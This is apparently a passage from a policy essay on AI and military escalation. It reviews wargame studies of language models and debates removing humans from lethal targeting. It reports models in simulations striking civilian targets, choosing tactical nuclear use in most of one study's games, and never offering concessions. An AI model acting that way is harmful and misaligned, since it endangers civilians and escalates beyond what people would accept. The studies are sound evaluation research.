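*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how national security experts and language models responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected their choices. The game had no nuclear options, and its models were from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, which companies have since replaced several times.

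### Newer models answering single questions

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, whether to order a military intervention, on a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely). He described five kinds of war and set each of seven factors to high or low, then ran each of the 640 resulting versions of the question 100 times. The average score was about 35. High domestic support raised it by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by about 23, while high civilian casualties lowered it by less than 6.

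He then gave four other models one of the five scenarios, a war over spheres of influence. Average scores for this scenario ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chupilkin emphasises how consistently the models weighed the factors, but his figures are more mixed. A high chance of victory lowered Claude's score by almost 8 points and raised GPT-4o's by less than 2. He also gave the models a clear estimate of the chance of victory, which leaders rarely have, and a score of 35 doesn't show whether a model would go to war.

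In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about nuclear escalation. They varied which country the model advised. In the escalation scenarios, they also compared the plain text with versions that added sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

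Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers on escalation and to threaten their use in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. Threats and use together averaged 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call the difference a bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. The added sentences had a smaller effect. The version that mentioned a strategic strike raised the rate significantly for three of the eight models, by at most 8 percentage points.

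The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The main weakness is the multiple-choice format, which left out responses such as consulting allies or asking for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of escalation questions, the models picked it 12 times out of 64. There were no human answers for comparison. Several of the researchers work for Scale AI, which also supplies AI planning software to the Pentagon, though they published the questions and answers for others to check.

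### Newer models in longer games

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted the Rivera design to study which targets models attack. Drinkall ran 90 simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, divided equally among the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. In each simulation, a single model controlled six invented countries for 14 turns. All three models attacked civilian targets. Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. When the models chose to strike a civilian or dual-use target, the average number of expected civilian deaths rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

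Those strikes were a small share of what the models did. Six countries with up to three actions each over 14 turns can take 252 actions, so 3.47 strikes would be about 1.4% of the maximum. Even a small share is concerning, because the possible targets included a hospital and a refugee camp. The casualty figures are rough because Drinkall based the value for each kind of target on only three past attacks, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating deaths.

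*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, every model announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could be different. Twelve of the games had an explicit deadline. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but they never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

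Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Its median peak on Payne's escalation scale rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) without a deadline to 900 (beyond a threat of strategic nuclear attack) with one. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, because only some scenarios had deadlines. There were also few games, and the models were competing to win, which may have made concessions look like failure.

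The models reached full strategic nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear action, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. Only the side that had the accident was told it was one. The rule was artificial, but it illustrates a real danger in planning an attack that stops just short of full nuclear war, because a misunderstood order or a faulty weapon could make the attack larger than intended.

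### One model in three tests

A third test from 2026, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), asked nine models, again including GPT-5.2, to advise the only nuclear power in a two-country game on its last move. Launching nuclear weapons guaranteed victory, and the other side could not retaliate. Touchent varied how badly the country needed the launch to win, wrote the prompts in four languages, and ran each combination 30 times.

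| Test | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Lead a country through a crisis over many turns | 17% of games without a deadline, all games with one |
| Touchent | Advise on a final move where launching guarantees victory | 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the situation and language |

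Part of the gap between the first two rows comes from the number of decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 32 decisions between the two sides. If, for illustration, each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 48% of games would include it at least once. The actual figure for all his models was 95%, so repetition cannot explain everything. His models also faced an opponent that escalated, and some faced certain defeat at a deadline.

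Later models therefore repeat the escalation seen in 2024, but mainly in games that reward winning or penalize restraint. When asked for a single recommendation, they rarely choose nuclear use, though they often suggest a nuclear threat. Escalation also depends on which models are playing. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in one of Payne's scenarios, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, whereas Claude against itself reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. The newest models in these tests date from early 2026, and their successors may behave differently.

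### Calmer leaders and faster crises

Lin-Greenberg's games suggest that drones can calm a crisis, while RAND's game suggests that automation can speed one up. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Lin-Greenberg studied what a country loses and RAND studied who decides how to respond. Leaders may be willing to overlook a lost drone, but they can't exercise that restraint if an automatic missile battery fires before they are consulted.

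Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaders retaliate with force after 60% of attacks on crewed aircraft but only 20% of attacks on drones. Replacing crewed aircraft with drones would cut the chance of retaliation by two thirds. Now suppose that automatic systems respond with force to half of the attacks on drones before a leader can decide. The chance of retaliation would then be 50% + (50% × 20%) = 60%, the same as for crewed aircraft.

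The benefit could disappear even without automatic retaliation. Because drones are cheaper to lose, governments may fly them closer to a rival's coast. If three times as many aircraft are shot down, a 20% chance of retaliation each time produces as many retaliatory attacks as a 60% chance did before. Once a battery has responded to the loss of a drone by hitting a crewed ship and killing sailors, leaders have less reason to show restraint.

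Governments may automate their response to an attack because automation looks threatening. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. Players in RAND's game similarly used autonomy to signal resolve. Automation may deter an attack, but if deterrence fails, it also removes the hesitation that could have kept the loss of a drone from escalating to war.

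### How far the results apply outside the games

Because nobody dies in a wargame, players may take risks that they would refuse in office. Drinkall cites a hypothesis by Emery (2021) that abstract, computer-assisted games encourage escalation because they hide its moral consequences. Touchent's test, whose prompt never mentioned civilians, offers some support. In the English-language runs where Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning easily, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs in which its reasoning included moral language and in 11 of the 17 in which it did not. This pattern is only a correlation, since the model produced the reasoning and the decision together, but it suggests that leaving the victims out of a game could affect the result.

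Most of these games use invented countries, which keeps players from repeating history. Jensen and colleagues' results suggest that the names matter. In a small sample of answers they read closely, a quarter of those written for China referred to its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. A model that escalates on behalf of "State Alpha" might therefore advise China differently.

The wording can matter even more. In the situation where Claude Sonnet was winning easily, it launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. When Touchent kept the English prompt but added an instruction to reason in English, the model launched in 93% of runs. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it launched in 37%. The effect is not universal, since five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language. Still, an armed force that tested its software with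 one set of instructions would know little about how it behaved with another.

Fielded systems differ even more from the models in these tests. A headquarters might give a model secret intelligence, rules of engagement and access to other software, and a staff officer might reject its recommendations. Drinkall thinks dangerous tendencies could survive when companies adapt a model for military use, and Pentagon contractors have already adapted one of Meta's models. Jensen and colleagues point out that the finished system could behave differently and needs its own tests. None of the five model tests from 2025 and 2026 measured whether a person would have accepted the model's advice. The tests are also poor evidence about automatic missile batteries, which sort radar tracks and follow firing rules but don't take national reputation into account.

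### What the experiments suggest about the two futures

The studies with people give some support to the controlled hybrid competition scenario. If leaders respond mildly to lost drones, and the public is less eager to avenge a cyberattack, rivals have room to put pressure on each other without starting a war. This depends on people choosing the response and on their patience lasting through repeated incidents, which a game about one crisis cannot test. Software that often recommends nuclear threats could make this future less stable, because officials might start issuing them routinely and the rival would find it harder to recognise a serious one.

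There is less evidence about total algorithmic warfare. RAND's game supports the idea that automated systems could start a war by accident, but it is only one game. The language-model games can't test a flash war because they proceed in turns, and each model has time to write out its reasoning before anything happens. None of the studies connected real automated weapons on both sides, and none followed a war between such weapons for months.

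Payne's games are more relevant to how such a war might end. His models never offered a concession, even when losing. If a government relied on similar software to draft its options, its leaders might not see any terms the enemy could accept. An armed force could test for this before a war by giving its planning software and a group of experienced diplomats the same losing position and comparing how often each proposes a settlement.

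## The case for removing humans from the decision loop

An officer's power to refuse is useful only if she has time, a working link to the weapon and few enough targets to judge. Advocates of delegation argue that a war between great powers would remove these conditions, that machines may judge better anyway, and that rivals won't wait to delegate. Few of them want people out of every decision, and most of the dispute is about when to remove them. Al Carns, Britain's armed forces minister and a former Marine, says in the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* that there must be a human in the loop but that forces must be able to remove the human "when required".

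Some advocates of delegating military decisions to AI would profit from it. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* describes a Senate hearing in which the subcommittee chair said the Pentagon wanted to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion in one year. A company that wants some of that money may still have sound arguments, but its interest is a reason to check its factual claims.

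### Too little time

The argument from speed runs as follows.

1. Some attacks arrive faster than a person can assess and answer them.
2. A defence that waits for a person will let some of these attacks through, and people will die.
3. Software can distinguish such attacks from harmless objects reliably enough.
4. So software should have the authority to fire at them.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made this case when arguing against Anthropic's limits on its model. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* gives two of his examples, a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond and a laser that shoots down drones while a base's soldiers sleep. Patrick Biltgen, a vice president at the defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, which sells AI services to the government, calls the human "the weak point in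 the loop" in SpaceNews' *Pentagon’s Golden Dome puts AI at the center of missile defense architecture* (2025).

Suppose a radar detects a missile 20 km away, flying at 1,000 metres a second, so it will hit in 20 seconds. The software takes three seconds to identify the missile, and the launcher takes one second to fire. The interceptor averages 1,000 metres a second and must meet the missile at least 4 km out. These figures are illustrative.

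| Seconds after detection | Missile's distance | If the software fires at once | If an officer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 km | Software identifies the missile | Software alerts the officer |
| 4 | 16 km | First interceptor leaves | Officer is checking |
| 11 | 9 km | First interceptor is in flight | Last moment to approve |
| 12 | 8 km | First interceptor arrives; a second leaves if it missed | Only interceptor leaves |
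| 16 | 4 km | Second interceptor arrives | Only interceptor arrives |
| 20 | 0 km | Impact if both missed | Impact if it missed |

The officer has eight seconds to decide, but if she uses them all, the defence has no time for a second shot. If each interceptor hits 70% of the time, independently, the missile gets through in 9% of cases when the software fires and in 30% when the officer uses all her time. She could reduce that to 9% by approving two interceptors at once, but this would use two for every missile, whereas the software would use an average of 1.3 by firing the second only after a miss. Against twelve missiles, she would need 24 interceptors instead of about 16, and would have eight seconds to judge all twelve.

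The third premise is the weakest. In 2003 American Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three allied airmen. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, cite trust in the system as a factor in Patriot's friendly-fire losses. Defenders of the argument can reply that people should make the decisions that take time before a fast attack begins. On ships with the Aegis air-defence system, a board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews each mission beforehand and prepares packages of automatic behaviour that the captain can activate. This helps when the crew knows what else will be flying, which is easier at sea than over a crowded front.

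Even people who want stricter rules accept the argument for local defence. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy proposal for Congress, would give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, but it exempts time-critical defensive systems. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the text of Directive 3000.09, also waives the usual senior review for the supervised defence of bases and crewed platforms, as the 2012 version did. The 2023 waiver also covers systems that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. The speed argument is weaker for these systems, because waiting for a person may mean losing only a machine.

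Michael's hypersonic example involves interception from space, not local defence. He told the Senate that the interceptor would have to hit the missile within 90 seconds of launch, before it released decoys. He considers this low-risk because the interceptor only hits something "that's trying to get you". But software would have to infer hostile intent from the first moments of flight, when an attack might resemble a test or a satellite launch. Destroying a rival's test rocket could start a war.

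The argument doesn't apply to planned strikes. If a bunker has stood in the same place for ten years and the attack is tomorrow, a ten-minute check doesn't delay it. A mobile launcher that will drive off in 15 minutes leaves less time to spare, but the check still fits.

Frank Kendall, US Air Force secretary from 2021 to 2025, takes the speed argument further. "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," he said in 2023, according to Air Education and Training Command's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. He would let people supervise but thinks that intervening would lose the fight. Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026) describes his flight in an AI-controlled F-16, where he judged the AI to be as good as the experienced pilot in the other aircraft. The flight is good evidence that software can manoeuvre in a dogfight, but much weaker evidence that software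 should choose which aircraft to attack, since a person can often decide that before the dogfight starts.

### When the link fails

Ukrainian drone units and the companies that sell them guidance software have made the argument from jamming familiar.

1. In a war between great powers, each side will cut many of the other's links to its weapons.
2. A weapon without a link must either give up or continue alone.
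3. If it always gives up, the enemy can defeat it with a transmitter.
4. So it should be allowed to continue alone.

The second premise is too simple, because some links are hard to jam. Both armies in Ukraine fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre back to the operator. But the fibre adds weight, can snag and limits range, so it is unsuitable for a weapon that has to fly several hundred kilometres.

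A more serious problem is that "continue alone" can mean either finishing an attack on a vehicle the operator has picked or searching an area for a target. In a search, the drone's reliability depends on what else is in the area.

Suppose software recognises 95% of military vehicles and mistakes 2% of civilian ones for military. In an area with five military vehicles and 200 civilian ones, it would flag on average 4.75 military vehicles and four civilian ones, so about 46% of its targets would be civilian. If the same software were used where there were five military vehicles and only two civilian ones, under 1% of its targets would be civilian. A drone's success in the last stretch of flight therefore doesn't show that it can safely choose its own target, although it might be able to on a front with almost no civilian vehicles.

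The Financial Times reports that Ukraine's Saker Scout drone uses computer vision to find and strike 47 preset categories of military equipment, as well as infantry. Infantry are the harder target, because a soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is no longer a lawful target but may look much like one who is still fighting.

Jamming can also make an autonomous weapon more dangerous. On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia, a member of NATO. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that one theory in the Latvian military was that the drones had locked on to the wrong facility by themselves, possibly after jamming disrupted them. The theory is unproven, but the danger is plausible because image software can recognise oil tanks without identifying which country they are in.

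Advocates can reply that limits should be built into the weapon. The Pentagon's directive already requires an autonomous weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise to stop or seek an operator's input. If jamming has cut the link to the operator, a weapon that can't meet those limits has to stop. If jamming has also cut off satellite navigation, the weapon needs another way to determine whether it is still inside the area. The case for letting a drone continue is stronger if it can compare the ground below with a stored map. Semafor quotes a senior American special operations officer who wants troops to be "careful" that AI delivers violence only where they intend it.

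### Hundreds of drones for each operator

The argument from numbers is partly about money. In the memo Vincent obtained, the leaders of the project to create the Autonomous Warfare Command define its mission as building cheap uncrewed forces quickly and "winning the cost exchange". Cheap drones lose some of their cost advantage if each one needs a trained pilot.

1. A great-power war will involve far more drones than pilots.
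2. One person can steer only a few drones by hand.
3. So software must steer the rest and share out their targets.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has tested how many machines one person can handle. Its OFFSET programme sent mixed groups of ground robots and small aircraft through urban training sites. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) describes a system designed to let one operator run up to 250 vehicles. The team brought 183 to the final exercise, 139 of them aircraft. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) reports on another system in the programme, which was used to test whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

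IEEE Spectrum reports that in a demanding multi-day experiment, people commanding more than 100 vehicles were overloaded only 3% of the time. Julie Adams of Oregon State University, who led the research, says in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that the commanders' estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold for a few minutes at a time, though they still completed their missions. In a two-hour mission, 3% is less than four minutes, but the overload could come when the swarm meets the enemy.

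These results support using software to steer vehicles, but they provide little evidence about targeting, because workload and completed missions don't show whether a commander would have noticed a wrong target. If each of 183 vehicles found one possible target an hour, the commander would have about 20 seconds for each, the same pace as the officer in the targeting cell who could properly check only six of her 180.

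Training more people to judge targets, instead of removing humans from the decision, can't solve the problem if hundreds of drones find their targets in the same minute. The memo did give the project's staff until 4 December to direct the services on career fields for robotics.

Advocates therefore propose that a person approve the mission, the area and the type of target, and that software choose the individual targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that software which assigns targets across many drones selects and engages them in the directive's sense, even if no single drone chooses its own target. By that test, the person who approved the mission is out of the loop for each target unless she can still intervene.

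Advocates can answer that commanders have never approved every shot. But a colonel who orders a company to clear a village leaves much of the judgement to her soldiers, who can see that a house is full of children and hold their fire. If she sends a swarm instead, her order has to supply any judgement the software lacks.

Whether such an order amounts to human control depends largely on how long her knowledge of the area stays accurate. Suppose she has checked that an area holds only military vehicles, but civilian vehicles enter at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that none has entered is about 78% after 30 minutes and about 5% after six hours. An approval is a real decision about what the swarm will hit if it lasts half an hour, covers a small area and names a type of target that is hard to mistake, such as a missile launcher, whereas approving strikes on "vehicles" in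 the same area for a whole day is closer to a guess.

### Machines that don't panic

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose research the US Army funded, gave the best-known version of the argument from accuracy in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*.

1. Soldiers sometimes kill unlawfully because they are afraid, exhausted or angry.
2. Machines have none of these feelings, and they can hold their fire at the risk of their own destruction.
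3. Machines could therefore come to commit fewer unlawful killings than soldiers do.
4. Once they do, using soldiers instead costs innocent lives.

Arkin requires machines only to be better than people, not perfect. He cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, published in 2006, in which about 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. An even clearer case came in 1988, when the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computers had recorded the aircraft climbing, but under stress the crew reported that it was diving towards them.

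Kendall agrees with Arkin but sets a higher standard. When AI is better at deciding whom to kill, he says, "let the AI do it", but it must start out better than a person at their best, and the force must be confident that it is. His example doesn't provide much confidence. He can easily imagine AI being perfect on a rifle range where soldiers must decide whether to shoot at pop-up targets. But the range's designers have already decided which targets are hostile, and the rifleman faces no enemy trying to fool him.

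Opponents accept that machines don't feel rage but expect errors from other causes. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* lists bad data, manipulation by an enemy and the difficulty of telling civilians from fighters without understanding the context. A software fault can also endanger more people than one enraged soldier, because it could affect every weapon that runs the same model.

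Public field evidence doesn't settle whether autonomous weapons kill unlawfully or by mistake less often than soldiers do, because nobody has published a comparison of the two in similar conditions. The old figures for Maven, in which human analysts did better, cover only image labelling. Ukraine's figures for successful drone strikes count hits, not whether the targets were lawful.

The human error rate is missing too. In *Autonomous military targeting*, an article for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) criticises Britain's defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without those records, the ministry can't show that a machine makes fewer mistakes than its own personnel.

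Comparing soldiers' and machines' error rates would require investigating many strikes, but not an impossible number. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill civilians in 5% of strikes and a machine does so in 2.5%. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, would need about 900 strikes of each kind. If the machine's rate were 4%, it would need about 6,700 of each. A campaign as large as the American one against Iran produces enough strikes, but not a careful, independent investigation of each one.

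Even good evidence for the third premise would not be enough to justify removing the person, because the choice is rarely between a machine alone and a person alone. If the machine errs in 4% of strikes and a person who checks its work catches half of those errors, the two together err in 2%. Removing the person would then double the error rate, even if the machine errs less often than an unaided soldier. Advocates can reply that tired people also overrule the machine when it is right. The intensive simulations Kendall proposes would help test this by recording when operators intervene and whether they needed to. If the interventions make the results worse, the case for removing the operator is strong for that task.

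### Rivals who delegate first

Kendall gave a talk at the University of Pittsburgh titled "Lethal Autonomy: The Future of Warfare Whether We Like It or Not". Feldman and colleagues, two of whom worked for the contractor ASRC Federal, likewise expected competition to reduce people to a marginal role in combat systems, "barring regulation through treaty".

1. China and Russia will let weapons choose their targets without approval.
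2. A force that waits for approval will lose to one that doesn't.
3. No government should accept losing.
4. So Western forces must delegate too.

The first premise is that rival governments won't insist on human control. Carns expects that adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop", and unnamed American officials told the New York Times, in the report that The Indian Express reprinted, that China and Russia are experimenting with letting AI make battlefield decisions. A spokesman for China's embassy in Washington responded that China had proposed international frameworks and called for "a prudent and responsible attitude". None of this is strong evidence of what either country would do in a war, because neither experiments nor embassy statements commit a government to a course of action.

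Even if the premise is true, a power has reason to copy its rival's choice only if that choice works, which is what the second premise claims. If a rival's batteries fire automatically at anything that flies like a missile, the best response may be to send decoys. To illustrate with invented prices, 100 decoys at $20,000 each would cost $2 million and could use up $100 million worth of interceptors. Feldman and colleagues themselves expect armies to make a permanent practice of finding and exploiting such weaknesses. In the earlier delegation game, too, each power does best to keep human approval when accidents are harmful enough, even if its rival delegates.

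Advocates have a good reply where speed gives a real advantage. A country whose missile defences wait for an officer's approval while its rival's don't could lose ships that it might have saved. But it would lose them to any fast missile, including one that a Chinese officer had personally approved. The case for delegation here therefore rests on speed, and the rival's own policy on delegation adds nothing to it.

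Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, which makes self-flying combat aircraft, makes a case based on deterrence. He says Russia, China and the United States are building AI arms as a deterrent and for "mutually assured destruction". The Lowy Institute describes a thought experiment by Horowitz that shows the difficulty with this argument. In an alternative Cuban missile crisis, American ships would fire automatically at any Soviet ship that broke the blockade, so the choice of war would rest with Moscow. The threat would work only if Soviet leaders believed the ships were automatic, and they might think it a bluff. A technical fault could also start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

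Michael objects on practical grounds to delegating decisions to AI only where a specific argument supports it. Anthropic offered him exceptions for missile defence and then for drone swarms, but he refused because he couldn't predict every use of AI for the next 20 years. That objection is reasonable when applied to a supplier's contract but less convincing when applied to government policy, which the Pentagon can revise as weapons change. Michael told the Senate that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating" and that he expects the rules to change more often than before.

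### What each argument can justify

The table gives the most that each argument supports if its factual premises are true.

| Argument | Decision a machine could take | Place | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Firing at an incoming weapon | Close to the ship, base or vehicle it defends | Missiles and drones, but not people or whoever launched the attack |
| Jamming | Finishing an attack that a person began; choosing a target only in rare cases | Near where the link failed; for choosing, an area almost empty of civilians | The object a person picked, or military equipment that is hard to mistake |
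| Numbers | Steering, and sharing out targets within an approved mission | A small area that people have checked recently | Equipment of a type that people have approved |
| Accuracy | A task on which the machine does better without a person checking it | Conditions like those of the tests | The kinds of target in the tests |
| Competition | None by itself | Only where another argument already applies | Only what that argument covers |

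On the island, the speed argument would justify letting the garrison's network shoot down the forty drones once they were close and behaving as if they were attacking. It would not justify an automatic strike on the fishing vessel, which was too slow to get far while an officer decided.

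## The case for keeping humans in the decision loop

When an officer has time to decide whether to strike the fishing vessel, waiting for her is worthwhile only if she adds something the software lacks. Advocates of human control say she adds judgement and can catch the software's errors. Their other arguments, based on law, responsibility and dignity, could hold even if she made as many mistakes as the software.

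### Cheaper prediction and the value of judgement

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a radar echo is a drone. Judgement means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth, such as how much danger to a fishing crew a garrison should accept to protect itself. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which makes judgement more valuable because decisions need both. Machines don't supply that judgement, because they don't understand why a prediction matters or when it stops mattering. Armed forces will therefore need more human judgement as they use more AI.

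The premise about machines is the most open to challenge, and Goldfarb and Lindsay themselves limit it. If someone can specify in advance what to do in each situation, software can apply one human judgement to thousands of cases. They expect this in logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and goals are clear. People keep the advantage in strategy and command, where data are sparse and judgements are difficult. Automation is dangerous when the goal is clear but data are sparse, because the machine acts on a poor prediction, as in their example of targeting errors.

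Advocates of delegation can fairly reply that shooting down a missile combines a clear goal with distinctive data, but in other tasks the enemy can influence the data. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever opponent to change the problem once AI is good at solving it. The island's claimant could do so by launching drones from real fishing boats with real crews aboard. Relying on people also has a weakness, because opponents will aim disinformation and moral controversy at those whose judgement matters.

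Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) argues that AI depends on good data and clear judgement, both of which may be missing in war. Language models have since made prediction and judgement harder to separate, because they can generate a plausible list of war aims or an argument that a target isn't worth the harm. But a government still has to decide whether it agrees. If Goldfarb and Lindsay are right, an army that uses AI to shrink a targeting cell from 2,000 people to 20 should spend some of the savings on people who can question the results.

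Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, draws a similar conclusion from his own mistake in *We Shot the Wrong People*. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in the Afghan mountains, his radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gun team all pointed to an approaching enemy. He authorised his men to fire, but they hit the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. He accepts that software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he would still not let it decide whether to fire. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers infer which from the context, while software compares pixels with learned patterns.

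Ramos concedes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. His claim that more data and computing power cannot overcome their shortcomings on the ground is harder to support. His own case shows that human judgement fails there too, so the dispute depends partly on error rates that nobody has measured.

### What Petrov's false alarm proves

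In 1983, the Soviet satellite system that Stanislav Petrov was monitoring reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. He later said he judged the alarm false because a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had shown nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches.

Petrov's case proves that a person can catch a warning system's error by drawing on knowledge that its designers did not build in, but it can't show how often people would do so. Petrov thought that his colleagues, whose training was purely military, might have reported an attack. Even if only one officer in five would have acted as he did, there would have been a 20% chance that such an officer was on duty. None of the past alarms came from a real attack either, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without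 thinking would have the same perfect record as Petrov.

Advocates of delegation can add that his reasoning could be written as a line of code, such as "ignore any launch of fewer than 20 missiles unless radar confirms it". But engineers would have had to think of that rule before the alarm, and a rival that learned of it would know how many missiles it could fire without provoking a response.

The case for keeping a person in the decision loop is strongest where waiting by mistake does much less harm than acting by mistake. A nuclear power whose forces can survive an attack is in this position, so it can leave the decision to an officer who is inclined to doubt the alarm, but a ship with a missile 20 seconds away cannot.

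### Which legal rules fit into a program

Three rules of the law of armed conflict govern most targeting decisions. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets them out, and the United States accepts the principles although it has not ratified the protocol. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, and never at civilians or soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means that limit harm to civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

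| Rule | What a program could do | What is hard to program |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Recognise a type of tank or missile launcher | Recognise surrender, or tell an armed farmer from a fighter |
| Proportionality | Estimate how many civilians are nearby and what the blast would do to them | Weigh their lives against an advantage that depends on the commander's plan |
| Precaution | Choose a smaller warhead, wait for a road to clear, stop if people appear | Notice that the intelligence is doubtful in a way nobody anticipated |

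Proportionality is the hardest of the three because it weighs civilian harm against military advantage, which have no common unit. A programmer could set a ceiling, such as no strike with more than five expected civilian deaths. But that would forbid a strike expected to kill six civilians even if it destroyed a launcher about to fire on a crowded city, and allow one expected to kill four for the sake of an empty army lorry. Most commanders would judge the other way round. A better program could give each target a value, but a bridge loses much of its value once the last enemy column has crossed it, and somebody has to know this and lower the number.

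Advocates of delegation reply that the law applies to the people who plan and decide on attacks, not to their weapons. A commander can weigh the harm before launch and send the weapon only where that judgment is unlikely to change, such as against a radar on an empty headland. This is a good reply, but it still has a human make the decision, only earlier. The legal argument therefore requires a person to decide on each attack, though not necessarily to approve each shot. How much this limits delegation depends on how long a single "attack" can last and how large an area it can cover.

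### Who answers for a wrongful death

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in his 2007 paper "Killer Robots", starts from the premise that waging war justly requires someone who can fairly be blamed for a wrongful death. He then asks who that would be if an autonomous weapon killed soldiers who had surrendered. The programmers may have warned of the risk, and a system that learns can act in ways they could not predict. Sparrow thinks it unfair to blame the commander who deployed the weapon, because she could not control its choice of target. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Since nobody can fairly be blamed, he concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

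In *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) extend the worry to battle-management software, whose parts can interact in ways nobody programmed. They also warn of a "moral buffer" between people and the killing.

The usual reply to Sparrow's argument is that commanders can take the blame. An officer who releases a weapon knowing that nobody can predict what it will do takes a reckless risk, and she can fairly be blamed for that even though she did not pick the victim. If others hid poor test results from her, they can be blamed instead. Sparrow's argument also concerns machines that make their own choices, and a missile battery that matches radar tracks against a list of threats is far from doing that.

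But the reply fails when the risk was reasonable. If a weapon wrongly kills civilians in one attack out of 1,000, and soldiers do so in three, a commander who chooses the weapon has behaved well, and nobody is to blame for the one bad attack. Advocates of delegation can accept it as an accident, like a death caused by a burst tyre. Sparrow's premise rules this out, so anyone who agrees with him has to prefer using soldiers, because someone can be blamed for their wrongful attacks, even though there are three times as many.

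After his own mistake, Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. But a person in the loop can also become a scapegoat. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where operators absorb the blame for a system they hardly controlled. If the officer who approves 180 targets an hour goes to prison over one of them, the wrong person has probably been held responsible.

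### Whether death by machine is a distinct wrong

Christof Heyns, then a United Nations special rapporteur, argued in 2013 that machines should perhaps not have the power of life and death over people even if they could obey the law. The argument assumes that killing a person respects their dignity only if whoever makes the decision understands what a human life is and could choose to spare it. A machine has no such understanding and treats the person as data. On this view, greater accuracy would reduce deaths, but it would still be wrong to let a machine decide to kill.

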